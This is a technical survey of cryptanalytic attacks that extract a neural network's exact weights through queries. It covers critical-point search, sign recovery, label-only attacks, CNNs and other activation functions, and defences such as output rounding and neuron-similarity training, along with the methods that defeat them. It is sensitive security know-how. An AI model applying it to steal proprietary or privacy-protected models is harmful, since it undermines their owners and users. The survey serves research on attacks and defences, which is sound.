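Cryptanalysts often begin with a reduced-round attack, which targets a version of a cipher with fewer rounds than the real one. Carlini and colleagues call their attacks on networks with no hidden layers (which are just linear functions) and with one hidden layer reduced-round attacks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison by calling the first few layers of a larger network a "reduced-round neural network".

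Carlini and colleagues concede three differences from ordinary cryptanalysis. Of these, the use of rounded numbers affects the attack most, and much of the attack's complexity comes from dealing with rounding errors.

According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the difference from block ciphers that matters most for extraction is that networks are piecewise linear. Near almost any input, a ReLU network is exactly linear, so a small change in the input has a predictable effect on the output. Designers of block ciphers choose their S-boxes to avoid this kind of regularity.

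The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and receives the network's raw output as a single number, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that every activation function is a ReLU. Carlini and colleagues consider only the ReLU assumption fundamental, because the attack relies on creases, which smooth functions lack, though other piecewise linear functions would also work. The assumptions favor the attacker. A service that accepts only whole-number pixel values, or rounds its scores to two decimal places, would not meet them.

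They do suit one setting, secure inference, fairly well. It uses cryptographic methods to let a user run a company's model without showing the company the input or seeing the weights. These methods hide the computation but not the information in the outputs, and Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers in the field had wrongly assumed the outputs would reveal little.

### A network with two neurons

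Suppose the target is

$$f(a, b) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 4b + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3) + 5.$$

The attacker knows that the network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, but doesn't know any of the nine numbers in the formula.

The attacker first looks for critical points along a line, for instance by fixing $b$ at 0.5 and varying $a$ from 0 to 4. Two queries close together at each end give the slope there. At $a = 0$ the output is 5 and the slope is 0, while at $a = 4$ the output is 23 and the slope is 4. The slopes differ, so there is at least one critical point in between.

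If the interval contained exactly one crease, the straight pieces at its two ends would meet there. These pieces lie on the lines $y = 5$ and $y = 4a + 7$, which meet at $a = -0.5$, outside the interval, so there must be more than one crease. The attacker splits the interval in half at $a = 2$, where the output is 14 and the slope is 6, which gives the line $y = 6a + 2$. This line meets $y = 5$ at $a = 0.5$ and $y = 4a + 7$ at $a = 2.5$. The predicted outputs at these points are 5 and 17, and queries confirm both predictions.

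A plain binary search gains one bit of precision each time it halves the interval. Once the interval contains a single crease, calculating where the lines meet takes only a few queries. If there are several creases, the prediction can match by coincidence, but Carlini and colleagues found that this did not happen in practice.

The next step is to measure slopes on both sides of the critical point (0.5, 0.5). At (0.4, 0.5) the slopes along $a$ and $b$ are both 0. At (0.6, 0.5) they are 6 and −12. The slopes therefore jump by 6 along $a$ and by −12 along $b$. Each jump is the neuron's weight for that input, 2 or −4, multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3. The attacker doesn't know the outgoing weight, but it cancels when one jump is divided by the other:

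$$\frac{-12}{6} = \frac{3 \times (-4)}{3 \times 2} = -2.$$

The neuron's weights are therefore (1, −2) up to scale. The neuron's value is zero at (0.5, 0.5), so on this scale $0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 + \text{bias} = 0$, and the bias is 0.5. The weights and bias together are the neuron signature. The original weights and bias, 2, −4 and 1, are twice as large.

At the other critical point, (2.5, 0.5), the slopes change from (6, −12) to (4, −14). Both slopes fall by 2, so the weights are (1, 1) up to scale and the bias is −3.

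The attacker cannot tell from the slopes which side of a crease is active. The first neuron could be $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2b + 0.5)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a + 2b - 0.5)$, since both have the same critical points. To find out, the attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5) and raises the recovered value by 0.1, leaving the other neuron's contribution unchanged. If the sign is right, the true value rises by 0.2 and $f$ rises by 0.6, from 5 to 5.6. If it is wrong, the true value falls below zero, the ReLU still returns zero, and $f$ does not change.

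Testing the second neuron takes more care because the first is active at (2.5, 0.5) and also affects the output. The attacker has to raise $a + b - 3$ by 0.1 while keeping $a - 2b$ the same, which means moving to about (2.567, 0.533). The output falls from 17 to 16.8, which confirms the sign.

With both hidden neurons known, the output is a linear function of their values. Three suitable queries determine its two weights and its constant:

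$$\hat f(a, b) = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2b + 0.5) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3) + 5.$$

This formula contains different numbers from the original but gives the same output for every $a$ and $b$.

### Working through deeper layers

In a deeper network, a search along a line finds critical points from every layer, but the attacker can still identify those of the first layer by measuring slopes at all of them. Near a critical point of a first-layer neuron, the later layers act as a fixed linear function, which affects only the scale of the result. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron therefore give the same signature. Carlini and colleagues expected points from later layers to give signatures that look random, so their attacker keeps only the signatures that appear more than once.

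After recovering the first layer and its signs, the attacker can calculate that layer's output values for any input and treat them as inputs to a network with one layer fewer. The same method then applies to the second layer, except that the attacker cannot change these values one at a time. Instead, the attacker takes small steps in random directions from a critical point of a second-layer neuron and calculates how each step changes the first layer's output. The slope changes measured along these steps give a system of linear equations for the neuron's weights.

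Another difficulty is that, on average, about half of the neurons in the previous layer are inactive at a given point. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so the attacker learns nothing about the weight applied to that output. The attacker solves this by combining partial signatures from several critical points.

Suppose a neuron receives four values and has weights (2, 6, −4, 10). At one critical point, only the first three values are non-zero, and the attacker recovers (1, 3, −2, ?). At another, only the last three are non-zero, and the attacker recovers (?, 3, −2, 5) after adjusting the scale to match. Combining the two results gives (1, 3, −2, 5). The overlap also serves as a check, since a different ratio between the second and third entries would have meant that the two points belonged to different neurons.

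### Why the signs took exponential work

The sign test in the two-neuron example works because the attacker can change one neuron's value while holding the other fixed. This is possible in networks that are sufficiently contractive, which means that each layer is no wider than the one before it and the attacker can produce any small set of values in the layer under attack. The second condition can fail even when the first holds, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

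Carlini and colleagues wrote that most small networks are contractive but "almost all interesting neural networks are expansive", meaning that some layer has more neurons than it has inputs. An attacker cannot then isolate each neuron. A function of one input shows why this matters. Suppose its slope is 4 below $x = 1$ and 7 above. It could be

$$4x + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) \quad \text{or} \quad 7x + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) - 3,$$

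which are equal for every $x$. In the first formula the neuron is active above 1, and in the second it is active below 1. To choose between them, the attacker needs to know how much of the slope comes from other neurons, and this depends on weights in later layers that are still unknown.

For the general case, Carlini and colleagues resorted to trying every combination of signs in a layer. The attacker first collects many critical points of a single neuron in the next layer by following its surface as it bends. For each combination of signs, the attacker calculates the current layer's output at these points. If the signs are right, one set of weights and a bias makes the next neuron's value zero at all of them, whereas if any sign is wrong, almost certainly no such set exists.

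A layer of $d$ neurons has $2^d$ combinations, but the attacker can test them all on a computer without querying the network again, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A codebreaker can similarly try every possible key on pairs of plaintext and ciphertext they already have. The attacker can also test each layer separately, so the work for different layers adds up rather than multiplying.

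Twenty neurons have about a million possible combinations of signs, which a computer can check quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$, more than $10^{77}$, which is far too many to check. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who later found a polynomial-time method for recovering the signs, noted that the networks in the 2020 demonstrations had at most a few tens of neurons in any layer after the first.

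The last layer avoids the problem. No ReLU follows it, so solving for its weights also gives their signs.

### Coping with rounding errors

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic. A real network rounds its results, and measuring a slope magnifies the rounding error. The attacker has to subtract the outputs for two nearby inputs, because inputs farther apart might have another crease between them. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant digits. If the two outputs agree in the first eight, their difference has only about eight useful digits.

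Carlini and colleagues measured the first layer's weights to within about $10^{-6}$. The error grew to about $10^{-4}$ in the second layer, which could make recovery of the third layer fail completely.

One remedy was to measure the slope for each input by stepping away from the critical point in both directions along that input alone. This allows much longer steps but gives only the sizes of the jumps. In the two-neuron example, the attacker would measure 6 for $a$ and 12 for $b$, without learning that the weights have opposite signs. To compare the signs, the attacker measures the jump with $a$ and $b$ increasing together. It would be 18 if the signs were the same, but it is 6, so they are opposite.

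A second remedy refines roughly recovered weights. The attacker uses them to calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, then searches near each predicted point for the true one. The neuron's value is zero at each true critical point, which gives a new linear equation for its weights. These equations rely on the locations of the critical points, which the attacker can find very precisely, rather than on small differences between outputs.

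The search sometimes finds another neuron's crease by mistake. Carlini and colleagues therefore solved the equations with a method from data-poisoning research that tolerates bad data points. Refinement reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or better.

*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's other outputs to reduce the errors further. A network with ten outputs has ten slopes along each input, and when one neuron switches on, each output's slopes jump by a multiple of the same signature. Combining these jumps gives a better estimate of the signature without extra queries. The improvement was clearest for networks that compute in 32-bit arithmetic.

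### Results

Carlini and colleagues compared their attack with the two attacks from 2019. In the table below, "784-128-1" means a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The error is an upper bound on the difference between the original's and the copy's outputs over the whole range of inputs tested, which corresponds to $\delta = 0$. The earlier attack is Jagielski and colleagues' for the networks with 784 inputs and Rolnick and Körding's for those with 10.

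| Network | Weights | Queries, earlier attack | Error, earlier attack | Queries, 2020 attack | Error, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | $2^{18.2}$ | $2^{4.5}$ | $2^{19.2}$ | $2^{-27.4}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | $2^{20.2}$ | $2^{5.1}$ | $2^{21.5}$ | $2^{-24.7}$ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{-3.4}$ | $2^{16.0}$ | $2^{-38.0}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | $2^{25}$ | Failed | $2^{17.1}$ | $2^{-38.7}$ |
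| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Not reported | Not reported | $2^{17.8}$ | $2^{-23.4}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Not reported | Not reported | $2^{18.5}$ | $2^{-40.4}$ |

(Carlini and colleagues list 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layer sizes give 620 weights.)

The largest network has 100,480 weights and recognises digits from MNIST. Recovering it took less than an hour and about three million ($2^{21.5}$) queries, or about 30 per weight. The copy's outputs differ from the original's by at most about 0.00000004.

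Carlini and colleagues summarise their results as $2^{20}$ times more precise than earlier work with 100 times fewer queries, but not every comparison shows both gains. On networks with one hidden layer, their attack was more precise than the earlier one but used two to two and a half times as many queries. On networks with two hidden layers, it used fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's attack, by a factor of 64 on the 10-10-10-1 network and about 240 on the 10-20-20-1 network. Rolnick and Körding's attack failed to recover the 10-20-20-1 network in ten attempts.

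Jagielski and colleagues reported near-perfect agreement for their attack, which they measured by counting matching labels on images of digits. The errors listed for it in the table, about 23 and 34, are the worst errors in the raw output over a much wider range of inputs. The researchers had also noticed that their attack got roughly one slope measurement in 10,000 badly wrong. A single wrong weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong, which affects the neuron's value on every input. This probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

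Functional equivalence was difficult to measure. For $\delta = 10^{-9}$, Carlini and colleagues compared the original network and the copy on a billion inputs. For $\delta = 0$, they matched up the neurons of the two networks, adjusted the scales, and calculated how far the remaining differences in the weights could change the output. With some networks the matching failed even though the outputs agreed almost perfectly, so they suspected that changes other than reordering and scaling can also leave a network's function the same. Rolnick and Körding describe one such case, in which one neuron is always inactive when another is active, so a small change in the weight between them does not affect the output.

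### How far the attack reaches

*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) described the attack as the only one yet shown to be practical for more than two layers. Later researchers found that it did not work on much deeper networks. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reported that, with faster methods for recovering the signs, most of the computation went into recovering the signatures. Until then, the main obstacle had seemed to be the exponential work needed to recover the signs.

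Liu and colleagues found that the signature method fails in practice beyond about the third layer, for two reasons. In deeper layers, the critical points often supply too few independent equations, so the method returns a wrong signature. Signatures from later layers, which Carlini and colleagues had expected to look random, can also agree with one another, so the attacker may mistake them for signatures of the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues devised corrections for both problems, but they still assumed a known architecture, unrestricted inputs, raw outputs and 64-bit arithmetic.

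These conditions still exclude many networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks in this line of work rely on high-precision arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it examines. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that adding noise to the computation or returning only the predicted label would easily break their attack, though they did not study defences.

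## Extraction with less information, and the defences against it

When Carlini and colleagues presented their 2020 attack, they said that query access is enough to extract a network's hidden parameters, but a footnote limited the claim to small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, 64-bit arithmetic, and exact inputs and outputs. (In a fully connected network, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer.) In cryptanalysis, too, someone often publishes an attack that needs favourable conditions, and others then try to do without them. Since 2020, researchers have removed most of the conditions in the footnote, but usually only one or two at a time and on small networks.

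### Recovering the signs in polynomial time

The 2020 attack recovered each neuron's weights and bias up to a scale factor of unknown sign. In most networks, the attacker then had to try every combination of signs in a layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

The main method is called neuron wiggling. The attacker starts at a critical point of the neuron and makes a small change to the input, chosen so that this neuron's value changes much more than the values of the other neurons in its layer, and then makes the opposite change. One change makes the neuron's value positive, so it passes through the ReLU and affects the output, while the other makes it negative, so the ReLU blocks it. The larger change in the output should therefore reveal the neuron's active side.

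The other neurons can make this comparison give the wrong answer. Suppose the target neuron changes the output by $c$ on its active side only, while the others together change it by $r$ on that side and by $-r$ on the inactive side. The total changes are then $c + r$ and $-r$. With $c = 3$ and $r = 0.4$, they are 3.4 and −0.4, and the attacker chooses correctly. With $c = 0.2$ and $r = -1.5$, they are −1.3 and 1.5, and the attacker chooses the wrong side. The attacker makes this error whenever $c$ and $r$ have opposite signs and $|c|$ is less than $2|r|$.

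The attacker therefore repeats the test at many critical points, where different neurons in the later layers are active and $c$ and $r$ take different values. In the researchers' experiments, 200 points per neuron were enough, except possibly in the last hidden layer. A neuron in that layer has the same outgoing weight at every input, so if the weight is small, repeating the test hardly helps. For this layer, the researchers used the fixed outgoing weights to set up linear equations whose solution gives all the signs at once.

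Their third method works mainly in the first few layers, where the attacker can still control each neuron's value. The attacker measures the output's slope in many directions from one input and solves for each neuron's contribution. A neuron that contributes nothing is inactive at that input, so the attacker can determine its sign.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues compare these techniques to a combination of first-order and second-order differential cryptanalysis, because the attacker observes both the slope of the output and how the slope changes.

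They tested the methods on a network that classifies the small color images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million weights. A 256-core computer found all 2,048 signs in about 30 minutes, a task far beyond the 2020 method.

The test covered only the signs. An attacker needs the neuron signatures first, and the researchers relied on the 2020 method for these. Liu and colleagues later found that this method fails beyond about the third layer. The result therefore removed the exponential search but did not show that anyone could extract a network of that size.

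### Using only the predicted label

Carlini and colleagues had expected that a service could stop their attack by returning only the predicted label. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes, while a single raw score takes up 64 bits.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes how researchers overcame this defence. Yi Chen and colleagues published the first cryptanalytic attack with hard-label access in 2024, but recovering the signs still took exponential work. At the Eurocrypt 2025 conference, Carlini and a new group of co-authors presented an attack that they argued runs in polynomial time.

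These attacks use the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they almost meet at the boundary. In a ReLU network the boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a neuron's crease.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how the bends reveal weights. Its output is

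$$f(a, b) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 4b + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3) + 5.$$

Suppose a service reports only whether this output is low (below 8), medium (8 to 17) or high (above 17). The boundary between low and medium follows the line $a = 2b$ as far as the point (2, 1), where the second neuron switches on, and then follows $2a - 7b = -3$. The boundary between medium and high bends at (2.5, 0.5) for the same reason. The line through the two bends, $a + b = 3$, is the second neuron's crease, so its weights are (1, 1) and its bias is −3, up to scale and sign.

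A point that lies on both a decision boundary and a crease, such as (2, 1), is called a dual point. In a network with three inputs, the boundary is a surface that folds along a line, and the crease of a first-layer neuron is a plane containing that line. One line lies in many planes, but two different fold lines from the same neuron determine its plane. Fold lines from different neurons usually share no plane, so the attacker can test whether two dual points belong to the same neuron by checking whether their lines lie in a common plane. The same reasoning works with hundreds of inputs. After recovering the first layer, the attacker moves on to the next, as in the attack on raw outputs.

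To find a neuron's sign, the 2025 attack starts at a dual point and follows the decision boundary in two directions, one that raises the neuron's recovered value and one that lowers it. On the active side, the change reaches the later layers, so a neuron in those layers tends to switch after a shorter distance. This doesn't always happen, so the attacker has to combine measurements from 100 to 1,000 dual points.

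The experiments in 2025 were less complete than the theory. Ito and colleagues report that the tests of sign recovery on trained networks used white-box access to calculate the direction of the boundary and to detect when neurons switched. Sorting the dual points by neuron also required a lot of computation. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, quote the 2025 paper's estimate that a simple method would need weeks to compare a million points with one another. The 2025 demonstration left out this computing time.

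Chen, Tang and colleagues sped up the sorting by calculating an approximate weight vector from each dual point and checking whether two such vectors are nearly parallel. Each check takes one short multiplication. Sorting 2,000 dual points took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the 2025 method.

They then used labels alone to attack a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the first layer's signatures in about three minutes with 21 million queries, and the second layer's in 4.2 hours with 1.8 billion. In the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 signatures. A researcher can run a network locally very quickly, but an online service answering 1,000 queries a second would take three weeks to answer 1.8 billion.

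### Neurons that almost never switch off

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo had already disputed the claim that hard-label extraction takes polynomial time. The claim assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. But some neurons, which they call persistent, are active on every input the attacker tries, so the attacker never finds their creases.

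The first neuron in the example above behaves this way. The network's output never exceeds 5 along the neuron's crease, while the decision boundaries lie at outputs of 8 and 17. An attacker who follows the boundaries therefore never meets the crease, even though the neuron's weights help set the direction of both boundaries.

The attacker's copy can omit a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing. A persistent neuron passes a linear function of its inputs to the next layer. If the attacker leaves it out, the calculated inputs to the next layer are wrong, and a single missing neuron can stop the attack.

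Canales-Martínez and colleagues had mentioned such neurons but found none that were always active in their trained networks. They expected the next layer's weights to absorb the contribution of any that did occur. Ito, Miura and Todo argue that ignoring a persistent neuron inevitably causes a significant error. In experiments on accurate trained networks, they also found that some neurons switch more rarely as depth increases, so the number of queries needed to see a switch grows exponentially. One reason is that ReLUs never output negative numbers, so the attacker can produce only some of the possible inputs to a later layer. A neuron's crease may lie mostly or entirely outside this range.

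The polynomial bound can still hold for a network whose neurons all switch often enough. The objection is that deep trained networks may not meet this condition.

Ito, Miura and Todo also proposed a way around the problem, which they call cross-layer extraction. The attacker recovers the persistent neuron's weights from neurons in the next layer, whose dual points are easier to find. Suppose the previous layer's outputs are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the current layer contains an ordinary neuron with output $q$, which the attacker has recovered, and a persistent neuron with output

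$$p = h_1 + 2h_2 + 1.$$

Two neurons in the next layer have the values $3q + 2p - 8$ and $-q + 5p - 9$ before the ReLU. In terms of the quantities the attacker can calculate, these are

$$3q + 2h_1 + 4h_2 - 6 \quad \text{and} \quad -q + 5h_1 + 10h_2 - 4.$$

The terms in $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the weights (2, 4) and (5, 10). A layer should get no direct input from two layers back, so these terms must have come through a persistent neuron. Both pairs are multiples of (1, 2), which gives the persistent neuron's weights up to scale. Its bias is part of the constants −6 and −4, and the copy does not need a separate value for it.

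The copy gives the same answers as the original on any input that leaves the persistent neurons active and the dead ones inactive. It may be wrong on the rare inputs that switch one of them, but an attacker who cannot find such inputs cannot learn how the original behaves on them.

### A complete attack from labels

In their later paper, Ito and colleagues replaced the walk along the boundary with a method that needs no extra queries to find the signs. It compares the direction of the decision boundary on the two sides of a bend. In the example, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is (6, −12) before the bend at (2, 1) and (4, −14) after it. The difference, (−2, −2), comes from the second neuron, which adds a multiple of its weights to this perpendicular direction once it becomes active.

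The attacker knows only the directions of these vectors, but can still calculate the cosine of the angle between each of them and the neuron's weights, (1, 1). The cosine is −0.32 on the inactive side and −0.49 on the active side. The values at a single bend can be misleading, but over many bends the cosine varies more on the active side.

Deeper layers require a correction because the earlier layers distort the angles. With this correction and 50 dual points per neuron, Ito and colleagues found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, excluding persistent and dead neurons.

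They combined this method with cross-layer extraction and several checks for false signatures, and carried out an entire attack using only labels. The targets were networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The attack recovered every neuron that was not dead or almost dead. Each copy gave the same label as its original on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs.

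Ito and colleagues believe this is the first complete black-box attack of its kind on trained deep networks. The paper on the 2025 attack already included a black-box demonstration, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

The copies are less exact than those made from raw outputs in 2020. The 98 percent figure measures agreement on random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, not on the pictures of digits or clothes that the networks are meant to classify.

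High agreement between a copy and its target does not by itself show that an attack has found the right weights, because later training on the target's labels can make up for mistakes in them. Biswas and colleagues adapted the code from the 2025 attack and disclosed that several stages read the target's gradients, hidden values and true weights, which no real attacker would have. When they stopped the search for signs from using the true weights, it recovered the signs less accurately, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the target.

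### Unknown architectures

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons each layer contains. The attacker uses the number of neurons to decide which candidate signatures to keep. Signatures from the layer under attack usually turn up most often, so for a layer of ten neurons the attacker keeps the ten most frequent.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover the number of neurons in a layer as part of the attack. They guess one neuron, then two, and so on, and carry out part of the extraction for each guess. If the layer has ten neurons and the guess is twelve, two of the guessed neurons do not exist. The next layer has no weights for them, so its recovered weight vectors end in exactly two zeros. These zeros do not appear when the guess is ten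 or fewer.

The sign test can also indicate that the guess is too low. In a layer where the attacker can control each neuron's value, the output stays the same when the attacker moves one value in the inactive direction and changes when the attacker moves it in the active direction. If the guess is too low, the attacker does not hold some neurons steady, so the output changes whichever way the value moves.

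Shen and colleagues also found ways to recognise the last hidden layer, which tells the attacker when to stop. They used raw outputs to carry out complete attacks on a range of fully connected ReLU networks, including expansive ones. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore weak protection for networks like these, and relying on it goes against Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Convolutional networks

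A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, to every patch of an image. Pooling often follows, replacing each small block of results with its average or maximum. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat. For this reason, Canales-Martínez and colleagues said that their attack would apply to convolutional networks without modification.

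Maximum pooling needed more work. A neuron's crease is visible only if the neuron has the largest value in its block, and the output also has creases where two values in a block tie for the maximum. A tie still provides information, because two patches of the image give the same result when multiplied by the kernel, which gives a linear equation in the kernel's weights.

Chen, Tang and colleagues exploited the repetition of weights in convolutional networks. In a fully connected network, the attacker has to find at least two dual points for the same neuron. In a convolutional network, the attacker can combine dual points from different neurons that share a kernel to recover that kernel. Using labels alone, they attacked a version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, with max pooling. They recovered both of its convolutional layers in 12.7 hours with 2.1 billion queries. The kernels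 contain 2,550 weights, arranged in 5 by 5 grids, with six grids in the first layer and 96 in the second. The attack did not cover the fully connected layers that follow.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that an attacker can also work out the design of a convolutional layer from its recovered weights. If a neuron's non-zero weights form a 5-by-5 square, the kernel is 5 by 5. The distance between the squares of neighbouring neurons shows how far the kernel moves at each step, and the number of different kernels is the number of output channels. They tested the method on the networks that earlier attacks had targeted and on one they designed to have more varied layers. They recovered every architecture, both from raw outputs and from labels, with only a few more queries than the attack on the weights already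 needed.

### Other activation functions

Some activation functions have a crease, like ReLU, but let part of a negative value through. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant, and PReLU does the same with a constant learned during training. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended extraction to PReLU, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended it to several others.

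Switching from ReLU to Leaky ReLU can even help the attacker. In the largest artificial network that Biswas and colleagues tested, their assisted attack recovered between 51 and 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. This is likely because an inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero, so the weights applied to its output have no visible effect, while a Leaky ReLU neuron still passes on a signal when its input is negative. The advantage did not appear in every network and layer.

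GELU, a smooth activation function that many language models use, resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its slope changes gradually, so a neuron has no exact switching point. Neither the 2020 attack nor that of Canales-Martínez and colleagues works on smooth functions. However, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* that neither smoothness nor keeping the activation function secret effectively protects against black-box recovery.

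A secret activation function is comparable to a secret S-box in cryptography. Unlike AES, the SASAS and ASASA constructions keep both their linear and non-linear layers secret. Ito, Miura and Todo mention these constructions because a network's linear layers are secret too. The comparison between activation functions and S-boxes extends theirs.

### Rounding the outputs

The simplest defence is to return less precise outputs. Tramèr and colleagues tested this in 2016 by rounding the probabilities that prediction services returned. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened their equation-solving attacks but did not affect their attacks on regression trees, which predict a number through a series of yes-or-no questions.

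They also considered differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record but does not aim to hide the model itself. For example, a learning algorithm that sets every weight to zero regardless of its data is perfectly private, even though anyone can guess the weights.

Very slight rounding stops the 2020 attack, because the attack compares outputs for inputs that are extremely close together. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded outputs to multiples of $2^{-31}$, or about 0.0000000005. This changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion on average, which no user would notice, but the attack failed completely.

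An attacker who knows about the rounding can move the inputs farther apart. Rounding to multiples of $2^{-31}$ changes the difference between two outputs by at most about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The resulting error in the slope can reach about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ if the inputs are $10^{-6}$ apart, but only about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ if they are 0.01 apart. A ReLU network is exactly straight between creases, so the longer step doesn't reduce accuracy unless it crosses another crease. Noman and colleagues used wider steps to recover models from rounded outputs.

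A wider step reduces the error from rounding, but it also makes the measurement less accurate because a smooth network is curved everywhere. The attacker has to balance these two sources of error. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested this on one component with GELU activations, rounding its outputs to four decimal places. The score for recovering the directions of the weights was only 0.33 with a step of 0.01, but 0.92 with a step of 0.30. Curvature measurements divide by the square of the step, so a step 30 times longer makes the effect of rounding 900 times smaller. At the shorter step, random noise of about the same size as the rounding also reduced the score to 0.33. According to the paper, these results do not rule out every defence based on rounding or noise.

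Coarser rounding would force the attacker to take still wider steps, which are more likely to cross other creases. In the extreme case, the attacker sees only the label. Attacks that use only labels show that even this does not always protect the weights, though it does increase the number of queries needed. Chen, Tang and colleagues needed about 13 times as many queries to recover LeNet-5's convolutional layers from labels as an earlier attack had needed from raw outputs.

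### Training neurons to resemble one another

*Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) proposed changing the weights instead of the outputs. It presented its method, TraintoDefend, as the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction, although *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* had proposed one in 2020.

The defence adds a penalty to the loss during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert^2.$$

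Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer. The sum covers the pairs the developer has chosen, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large difference between paired neurons increases the loss, so training pushes their weights together. The developer has to balance the strength of the penalty against the network's accuracy, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

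Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar neurons would switch on and off together. If two neurons switch between the inputs that the attacker compares, the change in slope mixes their weights, and the attacker can't recover either neuron's weights from it. Because the attack proceeds one layer at a time, protecting the first layer should be enough. In their tests, existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

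*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the attacks had failed for a different reason. Two neurons with similar weights still switch at different inputs, because their biases and the remaining differences in their weights separate the creases. Suppose the attacker is at a critical point of one neuron, where a similar neuron has the value 0.01. If that value changes by 1 for each unit of movement, the attacker has to move 0.01 before the second neuron switches, so a shorter step measures the first neuron alone.

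They checked this on six protected MNIST networks, using between 116,254 and 301,632 small movements around the critical points of each. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, no movement switched more than one first-layer neuron. With steps of 0.0001, 15 movements switched more than one, all in the same network. This happened in all six networks only with steps of 0.001, and then in at most 3.4 percent of cases.

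The defence had instead disrupted the sorting of signatures. The attacker collects signatures at many critical points and has to work out which ones come from the same neuron. The original attack treated two signatures as a match if enough of their weights agreed after rescaling. For neurons with 784 inputs, ten matching weights were enough, so signatures from different neurons with similar weights were easily matched. One false match also merged two whole groups of signatures, so errors spread quickly. In the four protected networks that Wu and colleagues checked for false matches, every first-layer neuron ended up in a mixed group, while four unprotected networks of the same sizes had no false matches.

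Their replacement, SimBreak, uses all the weights that both signatures contain. It finds the single scale factor that brings the two signatures closest together, then measures the remaining difference. For the signatures (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 12), halving the second makes the first three entries match, so a test that required only three matching entries would accept the pair. The best single factor for all four entries is 0.38, which leaves a difference of 19 percent of the first signature's length, so SimBreak would reject the pair if its threshold were below 19 percent. For (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 8), the factor is 0.5 and no difference remains. SimBreak also checks that the biases agree under the same factor, which distinguishes neurons whose weights are proportional but whose creases lie in different places.

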